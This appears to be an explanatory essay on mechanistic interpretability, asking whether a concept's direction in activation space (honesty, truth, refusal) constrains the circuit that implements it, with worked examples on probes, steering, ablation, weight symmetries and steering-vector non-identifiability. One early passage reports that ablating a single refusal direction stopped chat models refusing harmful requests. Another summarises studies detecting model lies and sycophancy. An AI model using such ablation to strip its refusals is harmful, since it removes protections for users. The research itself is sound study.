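# Does a concept's direction in activation space constrain the circuit that implements it?

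## What are a concept direction and a circuit, and what would it mean for one to constrain the other?

As a neural network processes text, its internal units take on numerical values called activations. A concept direction is a vector in the space of these activations that corresponds to a human concept, such as honesty, truth or refusal. Researchers often find that the activations at one layer lie further along this vector when the concept is present than when it is absent. Sometimes, moving the activations along the vector also changes the network's output. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Directions are much easier to find than circuits. A hundred or so example prompts and a subtraction can be enough to find a direction, while tracing a circuit takes many separate experiments. It would therefore be useful to know how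 much researchers can learn about a circuit from its concept's direction.

To find a direction for honesty, a researcher can give a chat model the same questions under two instructions, one to answer honestly and one to lie. The researcher then averages the activations at some layer under each instruction and subtracts one average from the other. The resulting vector separates honest runs from lying ones. Suppose that shifting an honest run's activations along this vector, towards the lying side, makes the model lie. The researcher has found one place where the difference shows up, but still does not know how the network produced that difference or what the later layers do with it.

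Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, turned the search for such directions, including one for honesty, into a research programme that analyses models in terms of representations rather than neurons and circuits. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

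Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods, and honest if it asserts what it believes, so an honest model with wrong beliefs says false things. Truth and honesty also differ in activations. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, computed one direction from true versus false statements and another from runs in which the model followed an instruction to be honest versus runs in which it followed an instruction to lie. When the model was told to lie but failed to, its activations still fell on the same side of the honest–lie direction as those from successful lies. That direction seems to reflect the deceptive context more than whether the model actually lies. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes for factual truth did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies,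 in which a model drops its own answer to agree with the user.

### How a transformer computes

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model. This list is a vector, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each number, called the activation space.

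The vector at each token position passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h₀ is the token's starting vector and the other terms are the updates from the two kinds of component in each layer. (The formula omits a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) An activation is therefore a total, and many different sets of contributions can add up to the same total.

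Attention heads, which make up the Attn terms, carry information from one position in the text to another. Each head has a QK circuit, which determines where it attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there. In the QK circuit, one weight matrix computes a "query" at the current position, and another computes a "key" at each position the head can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. In the OV circuit, a "value" matrix extracts a vector from the attended position, and an "output" matrix adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. In the honesty example, a head might attend from the last token of the prompt back to the word "lie" and copy over a vector that marks the instruction.

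An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (a common one sets negative values to zero), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Roughly, attention moves information between positions, while MLPs transform it and retrieve stored facts. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the activation into a score for every possible next token.

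### Finding a direction and moving along it

The search for concept directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak form, in which networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, from a strong form, in which they represent all or nearly all of them that way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples that cast doubt on the strong form, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form has plenty of support, but they argue that it is nearly impossible to refute, because its defender can always reply that a failed concept was not one of the "some". They recommend tying each claim to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. The choice of concept alone can determine whether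 a linear probe works well. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes told black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but told "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99 percent.

The simplest way to compute a concept's direction is to take the difference in means. Let μ₊ be the average activation over examples with the concept and μ₋ the average over examples without it. Then r = μ₊ − μ₋, and dividing r by its length gives a direction v of length one.

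Suppose activation space had three dimensions. Two honest runs give the activations (5, 3, 4) and (3, 3, 4), with mean (4, 3, 4). Two lying runs give (2, 2, 3) and (2, 0, 3), with mean (2, 1, 3). The difference between the means is r = (2, 2, 1), which has length 3, so v = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The projection h·v measures how far an activation h lies along v, and is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The honest mean projects to 6 and the lying mean to 3. A new run with activation (5, 2, 4) projects to 6, which is on the honest side of the midpoint, 4.5.

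An experimenter can now do three things with v:

- Read it. A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts from activations whether the concept is present. "Honest if h·v exceeds 4.5" is one. Usually an algorithm fits the probe's weights to labelled examples, and the vector it arrives at need not equal the difference in means.
- Steer with it. A steering vector is a vector added to the activations while the model runs. Adding −r to (5, 2, 4) gives (3, 0, 3), which projects to 3, the typical value for a lie.
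- Ablate it. Ablation removes the component along v, replacing h with h − (h·v)v. Here that is (5, 2, 4) − (4, 4, 2) = (1, −2, 2), which projects to 0. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

A direction is also specific to a layer, so a phrase like "the truth direction of this model" is shorthand at best. Yang and colleagues found that the true–false directions under honest and lying instructions were roughly parallel in the early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers and nearly opposite in the final layers.

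### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is part of a graph of the model's whole computation, in which the nodes are components such as heads and MLPs and the edges are the flow of information between them. Researchers usually score a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, which is the share of the full model's effect that the circuit reproduces when they set everything outside it to a baseline.

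The standard way to find the relevant nodes is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another and measures the change in output. Yang and colleagues ran a model under honest and lying prompts, then inserted average activations from the lying runs into the honest run, one attention head at a time. A few heads in the middle layers had a large effect, while most had almost none. Patching those few together recovered most of the shift towards the false answer, whereas patching the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

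Patching the same heads also rotated the true–false direction. Yang and colleagues conclude only that the rotation and the lying share some common cause, not that the rotation causes the lying. They had identified both a direction and a set of heads, but had not established how the two were linked.

### Decodable, steerable, used

The statement that a model "represents honesty along v" can mean any of three things, and papers slide between them.

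Calling v the honesty direction can mean that honesty is decodable along v, so that a probe can predict it from the projection. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability, that a layer's activations can predict refusal even if that layer doesn't compute it, since an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and refusal. Decodability can also be stronger or weaker. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, counts it as strong only if the same probe still works, without retraining, after the experimenter alters the inputs on which the concept depends.

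It can mean that honesty is steerable along v, i.e. that adding the vector changes behaviour as the concept would. Decodability and steerability don't guarantee each other. Ying and colleagues could decode truth across all their domains with a single probe, yet steering along such a general direction made performance slightly worse. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined 72 task-model pairs and found ten where a vector reliably induced the task but the logit lens could not decode the answer. Only three pairs showed the reverse. The logit lens applies the model's unembedding to intermediate layers without any further training, so a trained probe might have succeeded in some of those ten.

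Or it can mean that the model uses v: without any intervention, later layers depend on the value along v when they produce the output. Steering is imperfect evidence for this, because it can create activations that no normal input would produce. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a proof that steered activations leave the set that prompts can reach. Failure to steer is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use v. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports 400 attempts to change a model's answer by steering, all unsuccessful. The paper draws no conclusion either way, because these attempts were its check that the method worked at all.

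Removing components already present in the model's activations gives better evidence. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations behind a truth probe into many small components and ablated them in groups. Ablating components that affected both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27 percent of true/false answers. Ablating those that mainly affected the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 percent. So part of what a successful probe picks up may play little role in the model's computation.

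### What it would mean for a direction to constrain a circuit

Let v be a concept direction at a given layer of a given network. Suppose an experimenter knows the activation's projection onto v for every input in some range, and how the output changes when the activation moves along v. Which circuits are compatible with both sets of measurements?

The question has two parts, divided at the layer where v sits. The part before that layer concerns the writing mechanism, which computes the concept and writes it along v. Smith asks how far "with an Arabic feature" explains how a network recognises Arabic. The network might only check for letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might respond to grammar, and either could produce the same kind of feature. For honesty, one conceivable writing mechanism copies a marker from the word "lie" in the instruction. Another retrieves the relevant fact, compares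 it with the answer in progress, and writes the mismatch along v. If every lie in a dataset follows an instruction to lie, both mechanisms could yield the same v.

The reading mechanism comes after the layer and uses the value on v. A later attention head might respond to that value by attending to a false answer instead of the true one, or an MLP might reverse the scores of the two answers. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish how a representation forms from how it is used, and treat claims about the two as logically distinct. Work on a toy model of truth is mostly relevant to how the value is written, and work on the circuits behind refusal steering is mostly relevant to how it is read.

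The algorithm is the full sequence of steps from input to output. It includes the mechanisms that write and read v, and any route that bypasses v, so we could understand both mechanisms completely and still miss part of the algorithm.

The answer also depends on how finely we describe the mechanism. At the finest level, a mechanism is a set of weights. At the component level, it is a list of heads and MLPs with the connections between them. At the coarsest level, it is an algorithm, such as "find the instruction, retrieve the fact, reverse the answer", with no mention of which components carry out the steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a network's learned parameters as implementing algorithms, with different parts of the network carrying out different steps. Two networks could follow the same steps even if they used different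 heads and every weight differed, so a direction might determine the algorithm but barely constrain the weights.

A direction fixes a mechanism, at a given level of detail, if all the mechanisms compatible with that direction are the same except for trivial relabelling. For example, reordering an MLP's neurons along with their weights changes the matrices but not the computation, so the result doesn't count as a second mechanism. We have to decide in advance which mechanisms count as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes this point about representations, arguing that the linear hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

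A direction narrows a mechanism if it excludes some plausible candidates and leaves at least two that really differ. "Plausible" means that a network of this architecture could realistically learn the mechanism from this sort of training. Without that condition, almost any fact would count as narrowing, because one can always invent a contrived mechanism that it excludes. For instance, the fact-comparing mechanism could not have written v at layer 5 if v already separated honest from lying runs there and the model did not retrieve the relevant facts until layer 15, but several ways of detecting the instruction would remain possible.

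A direction leaves a mechanism open if it rules out none of the plausible candidates. If two or more candidates remain, the mechanism is non-identifiable from the direction, meaning that each candidate fits the available observations and interventions equally well. Non-identifiability depends on the evidence used, so patching the components themselves may still distinguish the candidates.

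## Can different weights write and read exactly the same direction?

Yes, and two neurons are enough to show it. Suppose a network has already computed two bits, a and b, and its next MLP adds c·v to the residual stream, where c is 1 if the bits agree and 0 if they differ. The MLP builds c from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Here are two ways to do it:

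- Circuit A: c = 1 − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)
- Circuit B: c = ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(1 − a − b)

Circuit A starts at 1 and subtracts the gap between the bits. Circuit B measures how far the sum of the bits is from 1, and the sum is 1 only when the bits differ.

| a | b | A's two neurons | A writes | B's two neurons | B writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
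| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

For every pair of bits, both circuits write the same value onto the same direction. If the rest of the network is the same, any probe, ablation or steering experiment on v will give the same result with A as with B. But B is not a relabelled copy of A, because A's neurons fire when the bits differ and B's fire when they agree.

An experimenter has to work upstream of v to tell the circuits apart. One way is to set a and b to values between 0 and 1. At a = b = 0.5, circuit A writes 1 and circuit B writes 0. Another way is to remove a neuron. Without ReLU(a − b), circuit A wrongly writes 1 for the pair (1, 0) but is still correct for the other three pairs. Without ReLU(a + b − 1), circuit B wrongly writes 0 for (1, 1).

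Training can produce pairs like this. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, the task of outputting 1 when two bits differ. Training from random weights produced six distinct networks, which fell into two families. Both families solve XOR, but their outputs differ on inputs other than 0 and 1. The similarities between the hidden-layer representations of the four XOR inputs in one family are also almost uncorrelated with those in the other.

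Reading v is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that steering one unit along v raises the score of the token "yes" by 2. One attention head might read v and add 2, two heads might each add 1, or one might add 3 while another subtracts 1. Steering measures only the total, so it can't distinguish these cases, but blocking one head at a time can. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that two heads with the same QK circuit as a single head can replace it exactly if one has α times its OV circuit and the other has 1 − α times, for any number α. Setting α to 1/2 gives the even split, and 3/2 gives the +3 and −1. All these versions follow the same algorithm, but a list of the heads involved would differ.

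### Changing the weights without changing the function

Some changes to a network's weights have no effect on its output for any input. Researchers call them symmetries. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, set out the main ones for transformers:

- Within a head's QK circuit, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the key matrix. The head attends to the same positions as before.
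- Within its OV circuit, one can do the same with the value and output matrices. The head copies the same vector.
- One can reorder the heads in a layer, or the neurons in an MLP.
- In MLPs with a gate, one can scale up the weights into a neuron's ungated branch and scale down the weights out of the neuron to match.
- One can rotate the entire residual stream, provided that every matrix that reads from it or writes to it rotates too.

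Only the last of these changes v. The others leave every activation in the residual stream unchanged, so the network still writes the same values onto v and reads them the same way.

There is a lot of this freedom. If a head's queries and keys have 64 dimensions, the invertible matrix in its QK circuit has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and its OV circuit usually allows as many again. A layer of 12 such heads then has 98,304 numbers that one can vary without consequence, plus about 479 million possible orderings of the heads. (Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the same symmetries as mathematical groups. Some ways of encoding word position reduce the freedom in the QK circuit.)

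By the standard set earlier, these changes are relabellings, not new mechanisms, but they can still mislead anyone who looks for a circuit in the weights. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied rankings of attention heads by the size of their gradients, which measure how much the training error changes when a head's weights change slightly. Doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves the output unchanged, but it halves the query gradient and doubles the key gradient. Kim applied such rescalings to trained text classifiers. Across 66 tests, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after was one in three. In one sentiment classifier, Kim used the rankings before and after to choose 22 heads to delete. The two lists differed in four heads, and the pruned models scored 94.84 and 50.92 percent. Kim also proves that a suitable choice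 of rescalings can produce any ranking. Activation patching avoids the problem if it replaces a head's whole output, because the rescaling doesn't change that output.

Relabelling may also account for much of the apparent difference between separately trained models. Li and Shen averaged the weights of pairs of such models in varying proportions. For two 160-million-parameter models from the Pythia family, the error of the averaged models rose 6.28 above the average error of the two originals. After a search for symmetries that lined the models up, it rose by only 0.18. For one-billion-parameter models, alignment reduced the rise from 4.60 to 0.23. The rise remained much higher for seven-billion-parameter models from another family, OLMo. The Pythia results are suggestive, but they don't show that the models contain the same circuits, because the search picked whichever alignment kept the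 error low.

Some weight changes also leave a network's outputs on the training data the same but might alter its outputs on other data. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify three sources of this freedom. If two activations always rise and fall together, a later neuron can use either. If later layers never respond to some combination of a layer's outputs, the weights that write that combination can vary. And if two ReLU neurons switch on for exactly the same inputs, their combined contribution to later layers can be split between them in many ways. Any of these patterns might fail on new data, and networks that had behaved identically would then behave differently.

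### How many weights does a direction determine?

Consider a linear layer with 50 inputs and 100 hidden units. It has 5,000 weights, 100 for each input, and the 100 weights for input i form a vector wᵢ. The hidden activation is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x₅₀w₅₀,

and its projection onto v is

h·v = x₁(w₁·v) + x₂(w₂·v) + … + x₅₀(w₅₀·v).

Suppose an experimenter knows this projection for every possible input. That determines 50 numbers, one wᵢ·v for each input, so the 5,000 weights have to satisfy 50 equations. The other 4,950 degrees of freedom remain. (Steering vectors have a similar freedom, because one can add any component that the later layers ignore.)

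The earlier example with v = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) illustrates this freedom. An input adds 1 to the projection onto v whether it writes (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) into the hidden layer, (1.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first hidden unit, or (0, 0, 3), which uses only the third.

If the experimenter records all 100 hidden units instead of one projection, 50 linearly independent inputs give 5,000 equations, which determine every weight in the layer. Twenty such inputs give 2,000 equations, compared with 20 from the projection. Activations therefore carry much information about the weights, but projecting them onto a concept direction keeps only one of the 100 numbers for each input.

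A full recording also has to be made in the right place to identify the circuit. In the agreement detector, recording the whole residual stream before and after the MLP for all four pairs of bits would not show whether the MLP contained circuit A or circuit B. Recording the MLP's two neurons would show which circuit it contained.

### What the rest of the hidden layer can do

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every possible solution for a network with two linear layers. The network computes y = W₂W₁x. The matrix W₁ turns the input x into a hidden activation h = W₁x, and W₂ turns h into the output. For any invertible matrix Q,

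(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁,

so one can transform the hidden layer by Q, undo the transformation in the next layer, and get the same output for every input.

At least in linear networks, different weights can write and read exactly the same direction. With 100 hidden units, Q can leave v unchanged and apply any invertible transformation to the 99 dimensions orthogonal to it. Every input then has the same projection onto v as before, and steering along v has the same effect on the output. This leaves 99 × 99 = 9,801 free numbers in Q, and almost every choice of them changes the weights both before and after the hidden layer.

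Braun and colleagues show that solutions can differ by more than the hidden layer's coordinates, which are all that Q changes. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't require, as long as W₂ gives it zero weight or cancels it out. An invertible Q can't add information to a hidden layer, so a network that carries this extra information is not a relabelled version of one that doesn't.

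Braun and colleagues then compare four classes of solution that all reach the lowest possible error on the training data but differ in what else the weights minimise. For each class, they ask whether the training data determine the similarity between hidden activations, measured as the dot product for every pair of inputs. Size here means the sum of squared entries.

| Class of solution | What it minimises besides the error | Do the data determine the similarities? |
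|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | The size of the overall map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | The size of the hidden activations plus that of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | The size of W₁ plus that of W₂ | Yes |

Without a limit on the weights or the hidden activations, a network can perform a task with almost any pattern of hidden activations. Braun and colleagues trained a network to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories (alive, plant, vegetable and so on). They found a solution that performs the task perfectly even though its hidden activations, plotted as a grid, form a picture of an elephant. The similarities between these activations don't reflect the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solutions, however, items close together in the hierarchy have similar activations.

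Those solutions also come much closer to determining the circuit. The training data determine both weight matrices up to a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer, except for how the network responds to kinds of input absent from training. The angle between two concept directions would therefore be determined, although the coordinates of each direction would still be arbitrary.

Networks may have small weights and activations because these make them robust to noise, but this depends on the kind of noise. For example, a network with a single hidden unit that should output 1 when its input is 1 could have incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and 1, or of 10 and 0.1. If noise raises the input to 1.1, both versions output 1.1. If noise instead adds 0.1 to the outgoing weight, the first version outputs 1 × 1.1 = 1.1 and the second outputs 10 × 0.2 = 2.

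Braun and colleagues prove the general version. The expected error from noise in the inputs depends only on the product W₂W₁, so minimising it imposes no particular structure on the hidden layer. The expected error from noise in the weights depends on the size of the hidden activations and of W₂, and only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise it. Even a network that generalises as well as possible can have an arbitrary hidden layer.

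The proofs cover linear networks, but experiments with a nonlinear one gave similar results. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted label for every training image stayed the same. The exact outputs did change, so they also tried changes that preserve more than the labels. They rescaled neurons, duplicated them, added neurons that don't affect the output, and changed weights that act only on pixels or combinations of pixels that never vary in the training data.

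With almost no noise, none of these changes increased the error on test images. Noise in the weights raised the error more in the rescaled, duplicated and padded networks than in the originals, though duplication had a smaller effect because the copies averaged out some of the noise. Noise in the images raised the error only in the networks with altered weights on the unvarying inputs. These results fit the theory, although a two-layer digit classifier is very different from a language model.

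Theiss and colleagues extend the mathematics to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They show that the symmetries they consider can change hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features. Larger networks allow more of these changes, so two networks that compute the same function can have almost uncorrelated similarities. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights removes this freedom, and each feature's strength in the hidden layer then reflects how much it contributes to the output.

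### When activations do reveal a connection

Sometimes a few recordings are enough to prove that a connection exists. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (Biswas and Fitzgerald, 2020) gives the example of a ReLU neuron with two inputs and output y = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). An experimenter knows the inputs and the output but not the weights.

When both inputs are 1, the neuron outputs 1, so w₁ + w₂ = 1. When the inputs are 1 and −1, the neuron outputs 0. A ReLU outputs 0 for any sum that isn't positive, so this shows only that w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0. Subtracting this inequality from the equation gives 2w₂ ≥ 1, so the connection from the second input must have a positive weight of at least 1/2.

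The same recordings don't determine the sign of w₁. The weights (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) all fit, so the first input might excite the neuron, have no connection to it or inhibit it. Among the weights that fit, the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂²), is 1 at (0, 1) and greater than 1 whenever w₁ is negative. If the experimenter knows that the length is below 1, then w₁ must be positive.

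The architecture also matters. If the neuron were linear, an output of 0 would mean w₁ − w₂ = 0, and the two recordings would determine both weights as 1/2. The same recordings can therefore show that w₁ is exactly 1/2, show only that it is positive, or leave its sign unknown, depending on what the experimenter assumes about the neuron and the size of its weights.

Biswas and Fitzgerald generalise this to many inputs. Let W be the maximum length of the weight vector, and suppose the input patterns are at right angles to one another and have length one. A connection from a given input must exist if the neuron's responses, taken together as a vector, have a length greater than

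W √[(s² + u²) / (p² + s² + u²)].

Here p measures how strongly the input's activity correlates with the neuron's, and the sign of the correlation is the sign of the connection. The quantity s measures how active the input was, in the direction that should have driven the neuron, when the neuron stayed silent, and u measures how much the recorded patterns leave out about the input. In the two-input example, with the patterns rescaled to length one, the threshold for w₂ is zero, so the w₂ connection is certain however large the weights are. The threshold for w₁ reproduces the condition W < 1.

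In simulations with 4 to 100 inputs, the number of connections that were certain grew in proportion to network size. It rose by about 16 for every 100 connections when there were as many recorded patterns as connections, and by about 7 when there were half as many. Every predicted sign matched the trained network. Measurement error makes the inference harder, because a weak response might really be zero, and a zero response gives only an inequality. When Biswas and Fitzgerald ignored this in their calculations, some of the predictions failed.

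This method needs the activity of every input to the neuron. For an MLP neuron that reads from the residual stream, those inputs are the full activation at each recorded position, but a concept direction gives only one projection of it.

### Which solutions does training find?

The counts above concern which weights are possible. Training doesn't pick among those weights at random, so knowing a direction might narrow down a trained network's weights more than the counts suggest.

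In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) compare two stacks of linear layers inside larger networks. The stacks may differ in width and depth and receive the same data in different formats. They are "aligned" if every layer of one has the same similarities between inputs as every layer of the other, up to an overall scale. Ziyin and Chuang prove that the solutions favoured by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, are always aligned, even though almost none of the minimum-error solutions are.

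The explanation involves the fact that weights that compute the same function can have different gradients, which also undermined the rankings in Kim's tests. Stochastic gradient descent takes steps of finite size and estimates each one from a random batch of data. To a first approximation, this adds a small penalty on large gradients, so training favors solutions with smaller gradients among those with equal error. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, argue that this happens quite generally, but that it removes only continuous symmetries, such as rescaling. Discrete symmetries, such as reordering the neurons, remain.

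Ziyin and Chuang point out that their proof is fragile. If training takes infinitely small steps and has no noise, the result depends on the initial weights. Weight decay, a common setting that penalises large weights, also breaks the alignment. This is consistent with Braun and colleagues' finding that small weights make the hidden layer predictable, because in their minimum weight-norm solutions the similarities depend partly on the format of the inputs. Two networks that receive the same data in different formats will therefore differ, even though each is predictable from its own data. Real networks are also far from perfect alignment. Ziyin and Chuang cite a typical score of about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect.

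The initial weights can also determine how visible a circuit is in the activations. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, review work on networks that receive two stimuli and a context cue, and must report the stimulus the cue selects. If the output weights start large, training barely changes the input weights, and the hidden neurons keep responding to random mixtures of the two stimuli. If the output weights start small, training changes both layers, and groups of neurons come to specialise in one stimulus. The activations differ, but in both cases the neurons active in a given context have input weights for the relevant stimulus that correlate with their output weights. The task requires this correlation, and an experimenter who looked only at the activations could miss it.

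None of these preferences would favor either circuit A or circuit B. Excluding the constant terms, the squared weights add up to 6 in both circuits, so a preference for small weights gives no reason to expect one over the other. No symmetry connects them either, since they compute different functions when a and b take values between 0 and 1. In the XOR experiment, the same training method produced both families of network from different random starts.

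## Is the direction itself unique, and does the model use it?

The previous section held the direction fixed and varied the weights. In practice the weights are fixed, and researchers choose a direction because it passes a test, such as steering the model towards honesty. If many directions pass the same test, researchers can't use the one they happened to find to identify a particular mechanism.

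Suppose activation space has two dimensions and the later layers read only the first. The steering vectors v = (1, 0) and v′ = (1, 1) then have the same effect. Suppose also that one attention head writes (1, 0) and another writes (0, 2). To find which head writes the concept, a researcher might take the dot product of each head's output with the steering vector. This gives 1 and 0 with v, but 1 and 2 with v′. With v′, the second head looks like the main writer, although nothing it writes affects the model's output.

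### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that real models are always in this situation. Let h be the activation at some layer and o the list of scores, or logits, for every possible next token. The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each score changes as each entry of h changes. For a small steering strength α, adding αv to h changes the scores by about αJv. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

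J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on every score. The vectors with this property form the null space of J. If it contains even one non-zero vector v₀, there are infinitely many equivalent steering vectors, because v + βv₀ works for any number β.

The argument is weakest in assuming that such a vector exists. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension of the activation, which Venkatesh and Kurapath put at about 50,000 rows and 2,000 to 8,000 columns. Because J has more rows than columns, it need not have a non-trivial null space. They argue that the effective rank of J is low, meaning that most directions have only a small effect on the scores. But a long enough vector along such a direction would still change the output.

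J also depends on the prompt, because the network is nonlinear. v and v + v₀ are interchangeable only if v₀ lies in the null space of J for every prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for a similar subspace in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small after layer 8, one that all the later components ignore, and found none.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space of J from activations on 200 prompts instead of computing it directly. They counted the directions along which the activations varied appreciably, about 60 out of 4,096 in a Llama model and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in a Qwen model, and treated the rest as null. But if each prompt contributes one activation, the activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 90 percent of the space in Qwen and 95 percent in Llama would count as null regardless of how the models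 work. Moving activations along a direction in which they rarely vary can also have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that their estimated null space matches that of J.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Experimenters usually measure one behaviour, not 50,000 logits. For a single score, J has only one row, the gradient g, and to first order any two vectors with the same g·v change the score equally. A hundred test prompts give at most 100 gradients, so in a 4,096-dimensional space, an experimenter can alter v along at least 3,996 dimensions without affecting the score on any of those prompts. The altered vector might still change other behaviours or fail on new prompts.

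### Did the experiments find equivalent vectors?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they took 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and computed v, the difference between the two sides' mean activations at the middle layer. They then steered with v alone and with v plus a random unit vector orthogonal to it, and scored the trait in the outputs with existing classifiers.

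They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average size of d ranged from 0.06 to 0.19 across the traits and models. The overall average was about 0.12, roughly what chance would produce with two independent samples of 100 outputs, so the added vector made no detectable difference.

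How surprising this is depends on the length of v, which the paper doesn't report. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns v by 45 degrees if v has length 1, but by less than 3 degrees if v has length 20, in which case the test compares two almost identical vectors.

The paper also gives no effect size comparing steering with v to no steering, since every reported d compares one steered output with another. One plot of the trait scores does include a steering strength of zero, and the discussion states that steering reliably shifted behaviour. The missing comparison matters because if v hardly changed the trait scores, any other vector that hardly changed them would match it.

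Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a second vector for each trait from the same prompts, using the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. Their most striking result was for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, an angle of about 123 degrees, yet d was only 0.19. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the same analysis could have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54. A simple check would be to steer with both signs. Opposite vectors have opposite effects to first order, so if both scored the same as v, probably none of the three was changing sentiment much.

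The paper's own logit measurements are evidence against a large null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath added to v a perpendicular vector of the same length. If that vector lay in the null space, adding it would not change the logits. In Qwen it moved them 85 to 105 percent as far as v had, and in Llama 54 to 84 percent.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But we would expect a ratio like this from geometry alone. Adding the perpendicular vector moves the activation by one length of v. Replacing v with a random vector moves it by about √2 lengths, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to v. If every direction mattered equally, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, and Qwen's five ratios all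 lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

Some of the trait scores did change. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average d was between 0.24 and 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test across different kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the larger values to high variance in the classifier scores, but d already divides by the standard deviation, so more variance would by itself make d smaller. The experiments suggest that a trait score often stays about the same while the rest of the output distribution changes a lot. This shows that a trait score is a poor way to single out a direction, but not that the model ignores most of its activation space.

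### Hundreds of orthogonal steering vectors

In 2024, a search by gradient descent found hundreds of mutually perpendicular steering vectors that each made the same language model write code. The search first optimized a vector at layer 8 to cause a large change at layer 16. It then optimized further vectors to produce nearly the same activations at layer 16 as the first, while keeping each one perpendicular to all the previous ones.

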